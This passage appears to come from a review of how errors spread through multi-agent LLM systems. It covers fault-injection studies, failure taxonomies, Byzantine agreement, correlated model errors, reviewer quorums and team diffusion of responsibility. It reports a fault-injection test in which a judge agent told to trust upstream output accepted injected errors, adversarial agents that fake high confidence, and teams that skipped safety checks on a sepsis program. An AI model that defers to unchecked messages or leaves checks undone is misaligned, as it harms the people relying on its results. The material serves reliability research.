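In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of faults on three existing systems. MetaGPT writes software in a series of stages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send an answer back for revision. In Camel, one agent instructs another, and the task in this study was to shop on a simulated website. The researchers ran each system with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 and injected 15 types of fault by rewriting instructions, altering agents' outputs or redirecting messages. For some of these faults, the table gives the share of originally solved tasks that the system still solved.

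| Fault | System | Still solved | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | MetaGPT | Over 93% | Ordinary code filters them out |
| Important details missing | MetaGPT | Over 90% | Later agents find the details in a shared pool of messages |
| Important details missing | Camel | About 67% | It has no shared pool |
| Plan that cannot work | Table-Critic | Over 89% | The judge sends the work back |
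| Plan that cannot work | MetaGPT | 44–56% | Each stage builds on the one before |
| False information | MetaGPT | 23% with DeepSeek-V3, 45% with GPT-5 | Recovery depends on the model noticing a conflict with the original task |

The systems coped well with faults that had a recognizable form. Code could filter repeated messages, and a failed tool call produced an error that prompted a new attempt. False information has no recognizable form, and Jia and colleagues created it by replacing facts, inventing reasoning steps, or removing expressions of doubt, such as turning a "likely" claim into a definite one. They don't report results for each kind of change, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm removing doubt does by itself.

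GPT-5's advantage on false information largely disappeared in Camel. Jia and colleagues explain that Camel's false information came mainly from the external environment, so recovery depended more on observing that environment again than on reasoning.

Jia and colleagues instructed agents to trust another agent's output unconditionally, then put errors into that output. MetaGPT and Camel solved none of their tasks. Table-Critic solved 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, the stronger model. With GPT-5, the judge usually obeyed the instruction and accepted the errors, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. This shows that a reviewing agent adds little protection if its instructions tell it to accept what it reviews. A tendency to ignore instructions isn't a sensible safeguard, though, since it would cause trouble when the instructions are right.

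Jia and colleagues conclude that systems with a revision loop are much more robust than linear ones. However, each system worked on a different kind of task, which weakens the evidence. Some of the gap between Table-Critic and MetaGPT may come from the difference between answering questions about tables and writing code. Bu and colleagues changed only whether later agents could see the original problem, so their experiment gives clearer evidence that access to information matters.

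### What failure labels leave out

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, the first large taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed it from a close analysis of 150 runs and published more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. MAST sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: poor system design or task specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. The modes include withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and incomplete verification.

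An annotator might label the proposal with 120 lung samples "incomplete verification". That label would be accurate, but it would describe only the end of the process and omit the source of the error, the catalogue. In their study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues criticize such labels for recording a symptom without showing where the error entered, what carried it forward, or whether anything in the run contradicted it.

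*MAADBench* (2026) adds "error propagation" to MAST as a separate category. Error propagation and reasoning errors were the most common failures for all five models tested. The error propagation count probably includes some unrelated failures, because the benchmark applies the label to any failed action that follows an upstream failure on the same puzzle, whether or not the first caused the second.

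MAST also includes little about broken tools. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures from public reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss bugs. They found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Failures of tools, APIs and infrastructure were especially prominent, although developers may report a broken API more often than poor reasoning. MAST's categories for coordination between agents were finer than theirs.

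*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests injecting faults wherever one agent delegates to another and using MAST's failure modes as a checklist. A test suite built only from that checklist could miss cases where a tool returns a false result and every agent communicates it properly.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies several failures that have no equivalent in MAST and arise only when agents work for different people and keep private information from each other. More detailed failure labels are harder to assign automatically. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models could sometimes recognize broad categories but struggled when a label required them to follow evidence across turns or decide whether a later reply had corrected an earlier mistake.

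### Designing messages and shared memory

The reader could send the analyst a structured record instead of a sentence:

- **Claim:** the catalogue returned 120 for human lung samples.
- **Source:** a link to the stored query and reply, with the time.
- **Checks:** none, and in particular no test of the organ filter.

The analyst could then open the query, see that the count depends on a filter, and test the filter. The harness should attach the link and require each later agent to keep it, since an agent that rewrites the record from memory may change or drop the link.

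Researchers have mostly recommended such links between agents rather than tested them. Wang and colleagues judged that provenance was one of several controls that could have addressed errors in their failed runs, but they did not rerun the agents with it. *MASIF* (2026) recommends linking claims about code changes and test results to the evidence for them. Its human reviewers had found 21 failures that the original annotations missed, and unsupported claims of this kind were prominent among them.

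Keeping the uncertainty in a message may not be enough. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted false search results almost as often with a low reliability label as with a high one. An analyst may read "not checked" and still use the count of 120. The harness can enforce the label more reliably, for example by keeping the writer from using an unchecked count until someone has tested it.

Checks at the handoff have better experimental support. *When Messages Go Wrong* showed that checking for required evidence and rereading the environment can repair an incomplete message if a sound source is still available. *Maat* (2026) proposes similar checks in ordinary code, which confirm that a message has all its required fields and that names stay consistent between agents. Neither check would catch the catalogue's count if the reader passed it on completely and consistently.

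Bu and colleagues' experiment also supports giving later agents the original task. In the lung study, the analyst would then have the user's request for human lung samples, but it would still not have the true count.

Choosing what to pass on matters more with shared memory, because one entry can reach every agent. MetaGPT's shared pool helped agents recover missing details, but a pool that accepts every message will also preserve a false count and make it available to agents that never dealt with the reader. One remedy is to hold new claims in a separate area until they pass a check. Liu and colleagues' harness at Zhejiang University does something similar for tool results. Jia and colleagues recommend checks between the stages of a pipeline, but they tested neither those checks nor a separate area for unverified claims.

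A false claim could still pass the checks in such a store, so the store also needs a way to withdraw claims. If every entry records its sources, the harness can trace what other agents derived from a false claim, much as a truth maintenance system does for a single set of beliefs.

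## When a second agent is an independent check

A harness that holds back a claim until it is tested often gives the test to a second agent. Whether that agent can catch an error depends on how it learns the fact. Two agents are independent with respect to a fact if each has separate access to it, so that no single fault can mislead both. Calling a model a second time does not create this independence. If the second agent checks the count of 120 lung samples by sending the same query to the same faulty catalogue, it will also get 120. A fault that misleads several agents or checks at once because they share a source, tool or model is called a common-mode fault.

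### What a majority is worth

Suppose three agents each give the right answer 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If three agents each make errors independently 10% of the time, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If all three instead repeat one source that is wrong 10% of the time, they always agree, and the error rate stays at 10%. The vote then triples the computation without preventing any errors, and three matching answers may look more convincing than one.

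Many teams fall between these extremes. Suppose a shared source misleads all three agents in 5% of cases, and the rest of their errors are independent. Each agent is still right 90% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 94.2% of the time. Adding more agents can never raise this above 95%, because the shared source would mislead them too.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting faults instead of agents. It considers groups of reviewers that must approve an action, such as deleting a copy of a database, and measures the smallest number of separate faults that could affect enough reviewers to get the action approved. If three of five reviewers must approve, and three of them read the same outdated monitoring data, the measure is 1. Three different models that read the same corrupted data also score 1. Three copies of one model with separate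 data sources score 2 when two approvals are enough, provided that the model itself is not the fault.

He and Yu prove that adding reviewers cannot raise the measure if the number of required approvals stays the same, since the original three can still approve the action by themselves. Requiring four approvals would raise it to 2 in this example but also make it easier for a mistaken reviewer to block a sound action.

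The measure depends on which faults one considers. Two reviewers that use different APIs may seem independent, but if both APIs read the same database, an error there could reach both reviewers. The measure also counts every reviewer a fault could reach, even though some might notice the problem. He and Yu support their theory with proofs and simulations rather than tests of language models.

### Agreement among unreliable members

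In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease described what they called the Byzantine generals problem. Generals surrounding a city must agree on whether to attack, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors who may send different messages to different colleagues. A component that may behave in any way, including sending contradictory messages, has a Byzantine fault.

Three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose a commander tells a lieutenant to attack, but a second lieutenant reports that the commander's order was to retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases. This is the earlier argument about two worlds with the same history, with messages in place of tool results. In general, a group of n members can tolerate f faulty ones only if

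n ≥ 3f + 1

For the loyal generals to reach agreement, there must be at least four generals in total if one is a traitor, and at least seven if two are. This bound applies when messages carry no signatures proving who sent them.

A protocol that tolerates Byzantine faults guarantees that all loyal members reach the same decision and that they follow the commander's order if the commander is loyal. It doesn't guarantee that the order is sensible. If four agents read 120 from the broken catalogue, pass it on honestly and agree on it, the protocol has met its guarantee even if 120 is wrong. As Wang and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, no deterministic protocol can guarantee even agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and one member may crash.

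### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (November 2025) that teams of LLM agents often tolerate more faulty members than the classical bound allows. Their teams of seven kept giving correct answers with six "malicious" members, although the bound for seven is two. The word "malicious" is misleading, because those six agents used the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo with an ordinary instruction to solve the problem. The normal agent used GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per benchmark on which weaker models tend to do worse.

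These faults were mild, judging by the agents' accuracy before they exchanged any messages. If six of the seven agents had always been wrong, at most 14% of the first answers could have been right. On the school mathematics problems, 63% to 71% were right, depending on how the team was arranged, so even if the normal agent was always right, the "malicious" agents must have been right more than half the time. On safety questions, where only 23% to 34% of the first answers were right, the teams solved between one and nine of the ten questions.

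An average over ten questions also can't refute the classical bound, which concerns what a group can guarantee against the worst possible behaviour.

In a second experiment, all six weak agents started with wrong answers, and the researchers' own method still found the right answer to every question. The method estimates each agent's confidence with a classifier trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal activations. It selects the answer with the highest average confidence, however few agents support it. In one arrangement, an average of only two of the seven agents held the right answer at the end, so the classifier had picked out a correct solution without the team reaching agreement in the Byzantine sense.

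In both experiments, the problem's text contained everything needed to solve it, so an agent that received a wrong answer could work the problem out again. An agent can't do that when the answer depends on an observation it doesn't have. Suppose six agents report the catalogue's count of 120 and the seventh, which has access to the freezer records, reports 30. The agents can't tell from the question which number is right, and the six have no reason to be less confident than the seventh. Zheng and colleagues did not test such a case, and their results give no reason to expect the team to choose 30.

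### When a faulty agent exaggerates its confidence

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) tested this confidence-based method against an agent that gave weak answers and always reported full confidence. Most teams had four strong agents, two weak ones and this adversary. After the agents exchanged messages, their majority answer was right on only 35% to 43% of a set of 100 mathematics problems, and it was never right on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition.

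In the alternative method, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the senders' reported confidence. It discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers that score below its own, then revises its answer. The majority answer was right in 79% to 80% of cases on the first set and 77% to 83% on AIME.

The method protects good agents better than it improves them. In one test, four agents using GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem alone. After they exchanged messages with three adversaries, their accuracy fell to 93% with the new method and 10% with the old one, so they would have done better not to communicate at all. The method also takes a lot of compute, since seven agents need 91 model calls to answer one question in six rounds.

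Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if agents can recognize a correct answer, and they left tool use out of their study. An agent can check another agent's algebra by reading it, but reading "120" doesn't help it judge whether the catalogue is correct.

### How structure and prompts affect resilience

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, first posted in 2024) had earlier examined which team structures cope best with faulty members. (It is unrelated to the paper on self-correction by Huang, Chen and colleagues.) According to a summary in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues introduced mistakes into agents' responses and compared three structures. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7%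 in the other two. Huang, Zhou and colleagues also tested two remedies: a Challenger role, in which agents question each other's outputs, and an Inspector, an additional agent that reviews them. These recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

The hierarchy's advantage does not hold for every fault. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, having a supervisor worked no better than a simple chain when messages were lost or damaged. A reviewer that can challenge a wrong statement still can't restore a missing one. Bu and colleagues' blind inspector likewise shows that a reviewer needs access to the original problem.

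Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, trained a language model to design the connections between agents and then adapted each agent's prompt to its position. In their experiments, each agent gave a random answer with probability p in every round. They defined resilience as the average accuracy over all values of p from 0 to 1, divided by the accuracy without faults:

R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

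where F(p) is the team's accuracy at error rate p. With ten agents and ten connections, their design scored 0.813 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.490 to 0.785 for four other methods. Twenty agents with 60 connections scored 0.853. Removing either the designed connections or the adapted prompts lowered the score. In one example, the design gave every agent the same number of connections, and the prompt told an agent to look for valid ideas in its colleagues' answers while watching for misleading ones.

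A team of agents handles random, independent errors most easily, because wrong answers seldom coincide. Adding agents usually helps with such errors, but this benefit does not carry over to agents that all consult the same broken service.

The four studies by Huang, Zheng, Lee and Zhou and their colleagues are limited because they put faults into agents' answers or messages and did not corrupt an environment that every agent shared. Yu and colleagues came closer by giving false information to every agent that read a shared input. This did far more damage than giving it to a single agent.

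### Different models, same mistakes

Agents with separate sources can still fail together if their models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and estimated the number of independent votes as

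n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such models would provide only about 2.6 independent votes.

The panel's majority was right in 72.0% of cases, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli calculated that independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

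People often disagree about these sentence pairs, and Kohli deliberately included many disputed ones, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose. But the estimate was also about two votes on a different kind of task, in which the models judged which of two responses was better.

Using more accurate models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer, and that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. Voting can also override a stronger model's correct answer. In an analysis of three agents, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) attributed most failures on one group of tasks to the two weaker agents failing together and outvoting the strongest. The analysis relied on a cautious assumption about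 how often this happens.

Using different models still protects against a mistake that only one of them makes, such as misreading a certain date format, but not against wrong documentation that all of them read correctly.

### Later stages that do not verify earlier ones

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested developers' common assumption that a later agent in a pipeline will catch an earlier agent's mistakes. It used debates among three agents and single agents that reviewed their own answers. In the debates, agents changed an answer in only about 1% to 21% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Across both methods, 53% to 94% of the changes produced a wrong answer.

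These percentages overstate the harm. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the changes replaced a correct answer, so most of the failed revisions swapped one wrong answer for another. GPT-4.1's accuracy on competition problems rose from 36.7% to 45.2% during the debates, even though 84% of its changes led to wrong answers. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 42% to 33%, which suggests that it gave up correct answers more often than the 2% figure implies. In these debates, a changed answer was weak evidence of a correct one, but the agents had no tools and could not obtain new evidence.

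A later agent may also defer to an earlier agent's message even when it has what it needs to correct the message. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies this problem at a single handoff and relates it to earlier findings that models drift towards numbers they have seen and towards the majority's opinion. To avoid this influence, the second agent should record its own observation before it sees the first agent's answer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes a related mistake, in which an agent treats another agent's report of evidence as the evidence itself.

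*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) argues that errors become harder to detect as successive agents rework them, and that the timing of a check matters more than which tool performs it. In the lung study, the count is easier to test while the query is still attached than after the writer has built a proposal on it.

### When every agent leaves the check to another

Agents may also check less because they work in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the other, the program recommended news articles, some of which contained misinformation. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal, and no program could fully meet both.

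With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two other models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves when working alone therefore doesn't predict how a team of its copies will behave.

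The researchers then tried several changes to the teams. The table gives each change's estimated gain in the safety score over an unchanged team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

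The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the finished program and able to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the whole program had to achieve. Naming a lead made the teams about as safe as single agents on the sepsis task but did little by itself on the news task. Combining the lead with the document worked best on both tasks.

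Reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't either. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists have observed among bystanders, who are each less likely to help when others are present.

The records of the sepsis runs support this explanation. In teams, agents were less likely to run the complete program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance. Only the team arrangements were randomly assigned, so the 84% does not prove that less checking caused the gap.

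All the models came from Anthropic, and the tools worked correctly. A lower safety score also reflects a choice between conflicting goals, not a false belief. The sepsis result still matters for error correction because any of the nine agents could have observed what exposed the problem. A team may not check a result, even when it could, unless one agent has that job.

### Two agents and two sources

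The institute in the lung study could apply these findings to its sample count. Suppose it also keeps a freezer inventory, which staff compile by scanning the label on every tube. One agent queries the catalogue. A second agent counts the lung samples in the inventory without seeing the first agent's answer.

The harness then applies a rule the institute set in advance. If the two counts match, it releases the number. If they differ, it withholds both, and a named agent investigates. This agent first runs the count identity on the catalogue and, if that doesn't resolve the difference, asks the curator. The two counting agents do not debate the answer, since neither would gain evidence from the other's arguments. In this case the catalogue gives 120 and the inventory gives 30, so the rule stops the proposal before the analyst can use the wrong count.

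The institute also has to find out where the inventory gets its data. If the inventory imports its organ labels from the catalogue, it is still an independent check on the ignored filter, but any sample mislabeled in the catalogue will also be mislabeled in the inventory.

Suppose each source gives a wrong count 10% of the time, independently of the other, and that when both are wrong, their counts match 5% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, the agent that uses only the catalogue would deliver 100 wrong counts. With both sources, the harness would release about 810 counts, on average fewer than one of them wrong, and withhold about 190. The catalogue would be right in 90 of the withheld cases. If the curator had to settle every conflict, at ten minutes each, the work would take about 32 hours, and the rule would also double the number of queries. If a fifth of the catalogue's errors came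 from labels that the inventory had copied, the harness would release about 20 wrong counts.

A third independent source would reduce the curator's work. If the harness accepted any count that two of the three sources shared, only about 27 questions would have no accepted answer. The number of wrong counts released would rise slightly, to between one and two, because more pairs could agree by chance.

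Having the second agent repeat the first agent's query on the catalogue would take fewer resources. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a similar choice, between a check that relies on the shared tool and a separate reviewer. In the model, the shared-tool check takes fewer resources and catches at least as many errors as the reviewer while the tool works, but it catches fewer when the tool degrades. When the fault is in the tool itself, only the check's performance in the degraded state matters, and repeating the catalogue query would catch nothing.

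Extra reviewers also add overhead. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report 38.6% overhead for their company's system, in which specialized critics can veto other agents' work. If the institute can't check every count twice, it can use the second source only for counts that lead to an expensive or irreversible step, and label the rest as single-source.
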